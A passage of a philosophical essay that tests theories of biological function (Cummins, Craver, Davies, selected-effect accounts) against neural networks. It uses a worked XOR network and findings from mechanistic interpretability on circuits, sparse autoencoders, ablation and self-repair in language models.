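| OR | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

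Someone who found this network and needed an OR gate would say that h₂ was the faulty part. The network gives 0 where OR requires 1 because h₂ becomes active when both inputs are 1 and the output subtracts it twice, which also explains why the network succeeds at XOR. The objection that the network doesn't fail at OR, because it isn't an OR gate, assumes we already know what the network is for, and Cummins's definition makes no reference to the intentions of whoever chose the weights.

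In Craver's terms, h₂ has one isolated description and three contextual ones. It always does the same thing at its own boundary, and the contextual descriptions differ only in which result of the whole network they mention. Removing h₂ would change the last output from 0 to 2. Whether that is damage or a repair depends on which rule we use to mark the answers, so we can't use the ablation experiment to choose between the descriptions either.

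We know everything about how this network works, so further research couldn't reduce the number of functions. The freedom to assign different functions comes entirely from the choice of which capacity to analyze. In larger networks, researchers can also choose among analyses of the same capacity, and further evidence can sometimes narrow that choice.

### Choosing the capacity

Researchers do explain why trained networks fail. Sharkey and colleagues mention a team that tested its account of a game-playing network by using that account to explain why the network sometimes missed the highest score and sometimes "hallucinated". If such an explanation cites what a component does, then by Cummins's definition the component has a function relative to the failure, just as the acetylcholine receptor has one relative to paralysis.

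The choice of task also matters when every task is a reasonable one to study. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. For circuits made of attention heads and other large components, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task about as much as ablating the circuit for a different task. These circuits shared most of their components, even when the tasks were unrelated. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but varied much more within a task. So a researcher who studies one task and names a head after its role there may be describing only a small part of what the head does.

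Many organs have several functions, so it is not an objection to Cummins that an attention head can have several too. The liver makes bile and stores sugar, and a physiologist who studied only bile would have an incomplete list of its functions. But the phrase "the function of this head" is risky, because it suggests that the head has only one.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a single capacity. The sentences used to test *indirect object identification*, for example, can vary in their grammar or in how many people they mention. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of such variants, drawn from four tasks and three models. Circuits extracted from one variant often failed on the other. For some pairs, including pairs of indirect-object sentences in all three models, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on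 the other variant. If the model uses different mechanisms for these sentences, a component may have a function relative to one variant and none relative to the other, even though researchers call both variants indirect object identification.

### Choosing the analysis

The XOR network allows more than one analysis even if we have settled on XOR as the capacity. We can treat both hidden units as logic gates instead of treating h₁ as a counter. h₁ is above 0 when at least one input is 1, and h₂ is above 0 when both are, so the output is 1 when h₁ is above 0 and h₂ is not. On this analysis, the function of h₂ is to prevent an output of 1 rather than to cancel a double count.

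We can test both analyses by swapping values. If we take h₁ = 1 from the inputs 0, 1 and insert it while the inputs are 1, 1, the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1, which we read as 0. Both analyses correctly predict that the answer will still be 0, and they predict the same answer for every other swap. They don't really conflict, because a count of 1 or 2 is also a sign that at least one input is 1. The counting analysis is more detailed, since it predicts the exact output, −1. Cummins could accept both, as he accepts that stirring has different functions in different recipes.

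Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, set out to count how many analyses a trained network allows. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit, and 85 of the circuits still computed XOR after they removed everything else. For each of the 85, they found an average of about 536 ways to read its units as logic gates that were consistent with the units' activity.

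They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of units that could carry out the intermediate steps. They counted a match as perfect if swapping activity between runs always had the effect expected from the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

In further experiments with different logic gates, larger networks had far more circuit readings. The median was 38 when each hidden layer had two units and 910,000 when each had five, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but this effect levelled off after four gates.

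These totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so a circuit presumably counts again when it includes an extra connection that makes no difference. But some explanations assign different gates to the same unit, and preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one. The researchers consider the reply that this may not matter, because an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful for predicting or controlling a network. That reply is reasonable for an engineer, but it is less help to someone who wants to know a unit's function, unless she is content with a separate answer for each explanation.

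Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a way to look for rivals. They searched GPT-2, an early language model, for a circuit that identifies indirect objects, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, about 4 per cent of those available in each case. Each chose the right name every time when the researchers set the contribution of every other connection to zero. The overlap between the circuits A and B was

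|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 96 / 2,351 ≈ 4.1%

which is close to what chance would produce. They also found a circuit with only three connections, and none of the three was indispensable, since removing any one still left other good circuits to find.

It doesn't follow that GPT-2 normally identifies indirect objects in two separate ways, because silencing everything outside a circuit makes GPT-2 a different system, and Cummins's definition requires an account of how the original system does what it does. Either of a person's kidneys could clear the blood alone, but an explanation of how a body with two kidneys clears its blood should mention both. Chen and colleagues do have some evidence about the whole network. When they removed either circuit and kept the rest, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, roughly what guessing between two names would achieve. They conclude that the computation is spread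 over many partly redundant routes, and that a circuit shows one of them.

Circuits that look different can also turn out to be the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models of different sizes, all for continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text, and varied only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but connections that seemed specific to one group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

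The researchers checked that their method could detect a real difference by training small models to follow two different rules, and it found separate mechanisms in those models. They compare the extra connections in the 75 circuits to spandrels, the architectural by-products that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used in 1979 to illustrate traits that selection had not favoured. The extra connections, however, are by-products of the search procedure, not of the model's design.

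This explains away some of the variety but not all of it, since the two circuits in GPT-2 had hardly any common core. The number of alternatives may also depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes tests of every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

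### Mappings that do the work themselves

Researchers who start from an algorithm must match its steps to the activity of a network. Because a network may spread a single step over hundreds of units, they first redescribe the activity with a mathematical mapping. They then test the match by swapping parts of the redescribed activity between runs. The more flexible the mapping, the easier it is to find a match.

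In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, including that every layer of the network preserves all the information in the input. Their experiments also covered networks that couldn't perform the task, which the theorem doesn't address. With a flexible mapping, an algorithm for comparing pairs of objects predicted the results of over 80 per cent of the swaps in a small untrained network, and an algorithm for identifying indirect objects predicted the results of all the swaps in untrained language models.

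Cummins's definition does not give functions to the parts of those untrained models, because the models can't identify indirect objects and so have no such capacity for an analysis to explain. The most likely explanation of the result is that the mapping, which the researchers had trained on the task, supplied the skill that the model lacked. This fits with the mapping's failure on test sentences containing names that hadn't appeared in its training. The theorem is more troubling for Cummins than the experiments, because it concerns networks that do have the capacity, and it implies that an analysis can pass every swapping test no matter how strange the analysis is.

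Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to an older argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. They reply that a network may implement all these algorithms, but few of them explain much. We rarely want to explain only the behaviour we have already observed. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If we say that she compares the pictures in each pair and then compares the results, we expect her to succeed with pictures she has never seen. An algorithm that matches a network only through a contrived mapping gives us no reason to expect the network to succeed on new inputs.

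This is close to the permissive reading of Cummins, but Geiger and colleagues decide which functions are worth mentioning by asking whether the analysis predicts new cases, instead of using his three measures. That standard is easier to test, but it doesn't separate the functions of h₂, since each of the three analyses is exactly right about every possible input.

Researchers could also limit how flexible the mapping may be. Many allow only linear mappings, which roughly means rotating and stretching the activity. In a later paper, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that this isn't strict enough either. They began with a rule that no competent speaker follows, on which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine one takes a plural verb, as in "the woman next to the counter are". A language model doesn't follow this rule. But its activity differs in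 one direction, **d**, between masculine and feminine subjects, and pushing it in another direction, **u**, makes a plural verb more likely. A linear mapping can join the two. If **b** is the model's activity on one sentence and **a** its activity on another, the swap has roughly the effect

**b**′ ≈ **b** + k[**d** · (**a** − **b**)]**u**

where k sets the strength. The part in square brackets measures how far the sentences differ in gender, and the formula converts that difference into a push towards a singular or plural verb. The swap therefore changes the verb as the rule predicts, although the model never uses gender in this way. The researchers call the result a parasite feature.

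No one would seriously propose that rule, so Sutter and colleagues also tested a plausible one. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a model might do the same. The researchers found a two-dimensional part of a language model's activity that seemed to hold the carried digit, because swapping it could change the answer from 91 to 81. But when they removed that part, accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. The model may have compensated for the loss, as networks sometimes do, but more probably it had not been using that part to carry.

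The analysis of the carried digit passed a demanding test but is probably false, and therefore inadequate by Cummins's own definition. So it is not an example of his account being too liberal. The experiment shows how hard it can be to tell whether an analysis is adequate, even with complete access to the system.

### Meaningful features in random networks

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found that standard analyses picked out brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this to the plausible explanations that several interpretability methods produce for networks with random weights, and recommends testing every finding against explicit alternatives.

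Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, earlier titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands, hoping that each feature will mean something. Another language model receives the texts in which a feature is active and writes a short explanation of the feature. To score the explanation, the researchers check how well it helps a language model pick out the words that activate the feature.

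Heap and colleagues did this for language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and for copies of the same models with random weights. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The scores fell nearly to chance when the researchers replaced each word with fresh noise every time it appeared, so the scoring wasn't simply too generous. But in the trained models, features from later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract, while features in the random copies mostly kept responding to one word or a few.

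A good score shows that someone has correctly described when a feature is active. It doesn't show what the feature contributes to anything the network can do, so it doesn't establish that the feature has a causal-role function. The ENCODE project's reports that a protein binds to a stretch of DNA have the same limitation. A copy of the network with random weights can't predict text, so its features have no function relative to that capacity.

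Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network could still perform a basic sort of computation by preserving patterns already in its input. If so, the network has a capacity to keep different words distinct as it passes them from layer to layer, and its features may help to explain that capacity. The features would then have functions by Cummins's definition, although nobody designed the network to do this and training had no part in it.

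## Which restrictions carry over to trained networks

On Cummins's definition, the hidden unit h₂ in the XOR network has at least three functions: cancelling h₁'s double count, supplying a fifth of the hidden activity, and making the network fail as an OR gate. A critic of Cummins would want to count only the cancelling as a function. But philosophers devised their restrictions for organisms, and some depend on features that a network may lack.

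### Simple units and difficult tasks

Cummins's measures require only capacities to compare and some organisation, so they apply to networks unchanged. An explanation rates higher on these measures when it shows simple parts doing something sophisticated together. A language model is an excellent example, because its units do simple arithmetic but together they can translate a poem.

Even the XOR network has a gap of this kind, because no single unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can compute XOR. The sum would have to be below the threshold when both inputs are 0 and above it when only one is 1. Two inputs of 1 would then raise the sum further, but XOR requires it to be below the threshold in that case. The hidden activity has no such gap, since the total is the same kind of thing as each unit's share. Supplying a fifth of the activity is therefore not a function of h₂ on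 the threshold reading of Cummins, and on the permissive reading it is a function but not one worth mentioning.

The network's failure at OR scores as high as its success at XOR because both are the same behaviour, produced by the same units, and differ only in which rule the outputs are marked against. No comparison between what the parts do and what the whole does could separate them. The network gets OR wrong only when both inputs are 1, and XOR is the only rule that differs from OR in exactly that way, so failing in this way requires computing XOR. This answers a possible objection that failing at OR is easy because a network that always outputs 0 would also fail.

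The measures exclude even less in a large model, because almost everything the model does is far more sophisticated than what a single unit does. Inventing a convincing but false court case, for example, is probably about as hard as summarising a real one. The score also depends on which components the analysis uses. An attention head that copies names is closer to the finished task than a single unit is, so an analysis into units will tend to score higher than an analysis into heads, even if the latter is easier to learn from.

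### Swapping the connections

Craver's account requires the parts to be organised, and one of Wimsatt's tests for organisation is to rearrange them. In a network, this has to mean changing which units connect to which. If h₁ and h₂ trade places but each keeps all its connections, the network computes the same thing as before, because a unit's position within its layer is only a label.

Suppose we swap the outgoing weights of the two hidden units, so that the output becomes h₂ − 2h₁ instead of h₁ − 2h₂.

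| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Original output | Output after the swap | Total hidden activity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 3 |

If we again read anything above 0.5 as 1, the network now always answers 0, which is correct in two of the four XOR cases. The hidden activity still adds up to 5, and removing h₂ would only lower it to 4. Craver can therefore dismiss the hidden activity as an aggregate, and he can support this with a definite experiment, whereas Cummins had to rely on a rough comparison.

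After the swap, the network still gives the wrong answer for OR when both inputs are 1, but it now also gets the two middle rows wrong, so it no longer fails only on the last row. The mistake on the last row also fails another of Wimsatt's tests, because removing h₂ corrects it instead of just making it smaller. So failing at OR only on the last row depends on organisation as much as computing XOR does, and Craver has to keep both.

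In the circulatory system, organisation included where the heart sits and the order in which blood passes through it. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat a network's computation graph, which shows which calculations feed into which, as a causal graph. Connections then replace position, weights replace pushing and pulling, and the order of the layers replaces timing. Researchers can use this order as evidence, as the biologists Craver describes use position and timing. For example, a head in the ninth layer of a language model can't prepare the input for a head in the fifth, except through a word the model has already produced.

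In large models it can be harder to tell an aggregate from an organised result. The later components of a language model change their contributions in response to the earlier ones. The model's final score for a word still looks like an aggregate, as the total loudness of the circulation did, because it is very nearly the sum of the components' "direct effects" (Rushing and Nanda, 2024, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*).

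### Units that belong to several features

The XOR network has the organised lower level that Davies requires, so he would still count both the cancelling and the failure at OR as functions. He would probably call the total hidden activity an aggregate, although he accepted that salt dissolving in water is hierarchical in a minimal sense.

Larger networks raise a question that seldom comes up for organs. A heart cell belongs to the heart and not also to the liver, but a unit may take part in many features. Imagine two units that store three features as directions, with one number for each unit:

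**f**₁ = (1, 0)

**f**₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

**f**₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later unit multiplies the stored activity by that feature's direction, adds up the results and turns any negative total into 0. If the network has stored **f**₂, the total for **f**₂ is 1, and the totals for the other two are −0.5, which become 0. Two units can therefore store three features, at least as long as the features seldom occur together, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

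We can't sort these two units into features as an anatomist sorts cells into organs. I don't think this refutes Davies, because his conditions don't forbid sharing, and a worker on an assembly line may help to make several products. The more serious problem is that a plane contains infinitely many directions, and if every direction were a component, it would be far too easy to find a hierarchy. Davies could count only the directions that later parts of the network use, which depends on the weights and not on anyone's interests.

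In a real model, researchers have to search for those directions, and the number of features they find depends on the settings of the search. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that this is a problem only for someone who assumes there is one true way to divide up a network. It also argues that the right level of description depends largely on what researchers want to do. Craver could agree, but Davies can't if the choice of level settles which components have functions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* reports a finding that might help Davies. When researchers train several sparse autoencoders independently, the individual features may differ while the broader subspaces they occupy stay much the same. The subspaces would then be better candidates for a real level than the features.

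### Whether there is a practice to appeal to

Amundson and Lauder could point to anatomy, which has textbooks and an agreed way to identify a bone. Interpretability is much less settled. Mueller and colleagues complain of "little unity in the field" and say that most studies use evaluations devised for that study. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that researchers also use the term "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways. It can mean research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, any research on a network's internals, the work of one particular community, or the whole field. They attribute this to a historical accident. Researchers in language processing had been studying the insides of language models for years when a separate group, which had begun with image models, took up the subject without engaging with them.

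The standard for a mechanistic explanation affects which functions a researcher would accept. Given the text ABABA, some language models predict B by using "induction heads", which locate what came after an earlier A. This account is a mechanistic explanation on the usual causal definition. Some researchers now require a complete causal path from input to output, and by their standard the account falls short because it omits how the model detects that the text repeats. If the analysis is therefore inadequate, the head has no function relative to it.

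Researchers' shared practices won't help much with h₂ either. Researchers rarely try to explain total activity for its own sake, but they often explain mistakes, so an appeal to practice would not rule out the failure at OR. Heap and colleagues also found that one widely used way of scoring features gives similar results for trained and random models, so it would be unwise to use that part of current practice to decide what has a function.

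### Components with ancestors

Amundson and Lauder's other idea, that scientists can identify a part by descent before they know what it does, carries over better. Developers often make a specialised model by fine-tuning a base model, which means copying its weights and training the copy further. Each attention head in the new model comes from a particular head in the old one. Anatomists had to infer descent from embryos and fossils, but a developer who saves copies of the model during training can follow a head from one copy to the next.

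In this sense, the components of a fine-tuned model are homologous to those of its base model, but the components of two models trained separately from different random starting weights are not homologous to each other. If both models have attention heads that copy names, those heads are analogous, like the wings of birds and butterflies. A model trained to imitate another model's answers may acquire that model's behaviour without inheriting any of its components.

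Homologous parts can do different things, as jaw and ear bones do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites studies in which an algorithm stayed fairly stable during training while the components implementing it changed. A function can therefore move from one attention head to another, even though each is still the same head. Researchers who have identified a head's function in a base model should test it again after fine-tuning.

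A theorist could also count as a component's functions only what its ancestors already contributed. This would not rule out any of h₂'s three effects in a copy of the XOR network that leaves h₂ unchanged, because the copy inherits all of them. The restriction would exclude only new effects, which may be the ones the developer wanted from fine-tuning.

### Adding the training objective

Theories based on survival or self-maintenance give h₂ no functions. The XOR network doesn't reproduce, and running it does nothing to maintain its weights. This may be the right result for biological functions, but it also rules out cancelling as a function of h₂. The nearest substitute for a goal is the training objective, a formula for the error that training is designed to reduce.

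Let w be the weight from h₂ to the output, and suppose we train only that weight. h₂ is active only when both inputs are 1, and the output is then 2 + w. XOR requires 0 there, so the squared error is (2 + w)². At each step, gradient descent moves w a little in the direction that lowers the error:

w ← w − η · 2(2 + w)

where η (eta) sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1 and w starting at 0, the weight goes to −0.4, then −0.72, and gradually approaches −2. If we train for OR instead, the error is (1 + w)² and the weight approaches −1.

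The objective therefore separates the two functions that every other restriction kept together. If someone trained the network for XOR, the weight is −2 because that value cancels the double count. The resulting failure at OR doesn't explain the weight, since OR doesn't appear in the formula. The objective also excludes the hidden activity, which is the same for every value of w.

This only works if we know the objective, and we can't infer it from the finished network. The objective may also differ from what the developer wanted. Suppose she wanted an OR gate but mislabelled the last row of her data as 0. Training would give her the same network, with w at −2. h₂ performs its function if we judge it by the objective, but it is the faulty part if we judge it by her intentions. A theorist has to choose which standard to use, as with any artefact built from the wrong plans.

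An objective can also favour behaviour that most people would call failure. A language model that learns to predict ordinary text lowers its error by reproducing common mistakes, because the text contains them. If a component helps the model reproduce these mistakes, doing so is one of the component's functions by this standard.

### Whether training is a kind of selection

A goal theorist can rely on the objective alone, but a selected-effect theorist needs a history in which components persisted because of their effects. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training supplies this history as a form of artificial selection, in which weights that reduce prediction error are more likely to survive, just as traits that increase fitness are. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) sets a broader condition, that some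 process determines which dispositions persist, and allows that this process can take place within a single organism.

The analogy has a gap, because gradient descent adjusts a single network instead of favouring some members of a population over others. When w moved from 0 to −0.4, the procedure calculated which small change would help, made it and discarded the old value. There was no competing network with w at +0.4 to eliminate.

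This doesn't matter for Wright, who asked only whether a thing is there because of what it does, and the weight is −2 because of what it does. But Neander requires natural selection acting on genes, so for her nothing in a network has a selected-effect function. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) says it is unclear whether language models undergo the relevant kind of selection, but notes that on some prominent theories learning is enough.

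Developers keep some models, discard others, and copy the ones they keep. This is selection in a real population, but it selects whole models. A component can therefore survive because it belongs to a successful model, whatever the component itself does.

Garson requires the members of a population to affect one another's chances, and there is some evidence of this inside a single network. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round at some value p, as 9 + 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Such networks arrange the numbers in circles. The circle with frequency k places the number t at

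(cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p))

If p is 59, there are 29 circles, and a network with random weights contains faint traces of all of them. Usually only three to five survived training. More survived when the network had more room to represent each number, as expected if the circles were competing for space. They also worked in combination, since a network restricted to one circle couldn't do the task, but a network with three had almost no error.

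This comes close to Garson's condition, but the best-supported predictor of whether a circle would survive was its initial strength. When the researchers artificially strengthened one circle before training, it nearly always survived. So usefulness explains why the network has circles at all, but initial strength largely explains which ones it kept. Biological variants can also spread by luck rather than usefulness. These circles are patterns across many units in a very small network, and we would need further evidence to show that the attention heads of a language model compete in the same way.

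### Leftovers and by-products

Even if training counts as selection, a component may be there for some other reason. Naomi Saphra, who studies how networks develop, gives an example in the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). Networks that classify images often develop units that respond strongly to one class, such as cats. When researchers prevented such units from forming during training, performance improved, which suggests that the networks didn't need them. In an earlier essay, The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra compares some features to the human tailbone, which lost its original use, and others to junk DNA. Saphra acknowledges that gradient descent isn't literally evolution, and recommends studying several saved copies from training instead of only the last one.

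Godfrey-Smith's version of the selected-effect theory, which counts only recent selection, has a rough counterpart here. Many training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · dL/dw

Here λ sets the strength of the decay, L is the error, and dL/dw is how fast the error rises as w increases. If w makes no difference to the error, the last term is 0 and the weight shrinks toward 0, whereas without decay it could keep its value. A weight that has stayed large for a long time has therefore probably been reducing the error recently.

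This test is imperfect. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes how a model might form specialised heads early in training and later develop a better method that doesn't need them. By then, other parts of the network may already cancel the noise that the heads produce. Removing the heads would do harm, because those parts would still be correcting for noise that was no longer there. Training would therefore tend to preserve heads that contribute nothing to the task.

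### Training again for something else

Most language models go through more than one kind of training. Developers first train a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Many then use human feedback. People rank the model's answers, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and the developers train the model to produce answers that network scores highly.

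*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that functions can change, as when Play-Doh, originally a wallpaper cleaner, became a toy after children started playing with it. The paper compares the view that language models only predict words to the view that genes are the only units of selection, and regards both as reductive. *The Vector Grounding Problem* distinguishes a model's proximate function, predicting the next word, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. If people reward true answers, producing them can become one of the model's ultimate functions. A false answer is then a failure even if it was the most likely continuation.

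Suppose we retrain the XOR network's weight w for OR, starting from −2 with the same step size as before. When both inputs are 1, the output rises to 0.2, 0.36, 0.488 and then 0.59. We would still read the first three values as 0, so for those three steps the network still computes XOR although its objective is now OR. A theorist who goes by the current objective will say that h₂ is already failing at its job of reducing the count from 2 to 1. One who goes by the history that produced the weight will say that h₂ still has its old function. Both can use the training record, but the record gives them no basis for choosing which part of it to use.

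### Relevance and role

Ablation can show that a component is causally relevant. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* proposes that to show the component's causal role, researchers must also state what operation it performs and test predictions that other accounts wouldn't make.

The paper's evidence comes partly from zebra finches. If researchers temporarily silence a certain region of the finch's brain, the bird's song is disrupted at once. But the song recovers after a while when they permanently destroy the same region, so the region can't be indispensable for singing. Silencing it upsets other circuits that depend on its signals and need time to adjust.

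A network with fixed weights can't recover over several days, but it can compensate within a single run. Rushing and Nanda studied this by replacing the output of one attention head with its output on unrelated text. They compared the change in the model's score for the correct next word with the change in the head's own direct effect:

self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score but the score falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, though it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

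Part of the cause was surprisingly mundane. Language models rescale their activity before producing an answer, by dividing it by a number S that depends on its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activity smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains counts for more. The change in the score is

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

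Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so rescaling alone makes up for more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

This also affects whether contributing to total hidden activity counts as a function. Nothing in the XOR network depends on that total, so h₂'s contribution explains nothing beyond the total itself. In a language model, the overall size of the activity determines how much every component counts, so contributing to it could be part of a serious explanation of the model's answers. Heart sounds similarly gained an explanatory role once a doctor was listening to them.

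Other components compensate more actively. When researchers silence the heads that copy names in GPT-2, some later "backup" heads attend more to the name and raise its score. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found a different mechanism in two other heads, which normally lower the score of a word that the model is already about to produce. Silencing the copying heads leaves these two with less to suppress, so they lower the score by less, and this accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair. By Cummins's definition, the function of a backup head is to stand in for a missing one, relative to the model's capacity to withstand damage. But unless the training procedure switched heads off at random, as some do, the objective never rewarded any head for standing in.

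Ablation can therefore make a component look less or more important to a task than it is. The effect may be small because other components compensated, or large because they depended on the missing part in ways that have little to do with the task. Saphra makes the second point in the Quanta Magazine interview. If removing a unit makes a model bad at French, the unit might matter to French, or it might just interact strongly with everything else.

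In the XOR network, ablating h₂ shows that it is relevant, but not whether it subtracts from a count or acts as a switch that blocks an output of 1. Setting h₂ to ½ while both inputs are 1 could give evidence of its role. If h₂ is a switch, it is still on, so the output should stay at 0. Instead, the output is 2 − 2 × ½ = 1, as the counting account predicts. A defender of the switch account can reply that h₂ is never ½ when the inputs are 0s and 1s, so the test only decides between the accounts if they are supposed to hold outside normal use.

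Neither result removes the failure at OR, because h₂ causes the failure by the same subtraction. Evidence about roles helps researchers reject false analyses, but the analysis of the failure is true. The table shows how each restriction affects h₂'s three functions, assuming someone trained the network for XOR.

| Restriction | Cancelling the double count, for XOR | Supplying a fifth of the hidden activity | Making the network fail at OR |
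|---|---|---|---|
| Cummins's measures | Kept | Removed on the threshold reading; trivial on the permissive one | Kept |
| Craver's organisation | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| Davies's hierarchy | Kept | Probably removed | Kept |
| Amundson and Lauder's appeal to practice | Kept | Removed, unless researchers find a use for it | Kept |
| Ancestry without selection | Kept if inherited | Kept if inherited | Kept if inherited |
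| Survival or self-maintenance | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Training objective, as a goal | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Training history, as selection | Kept, if selection needs no population | Removed | Removed |
| Evidence of a causal role | Kept | Kept | Kept |
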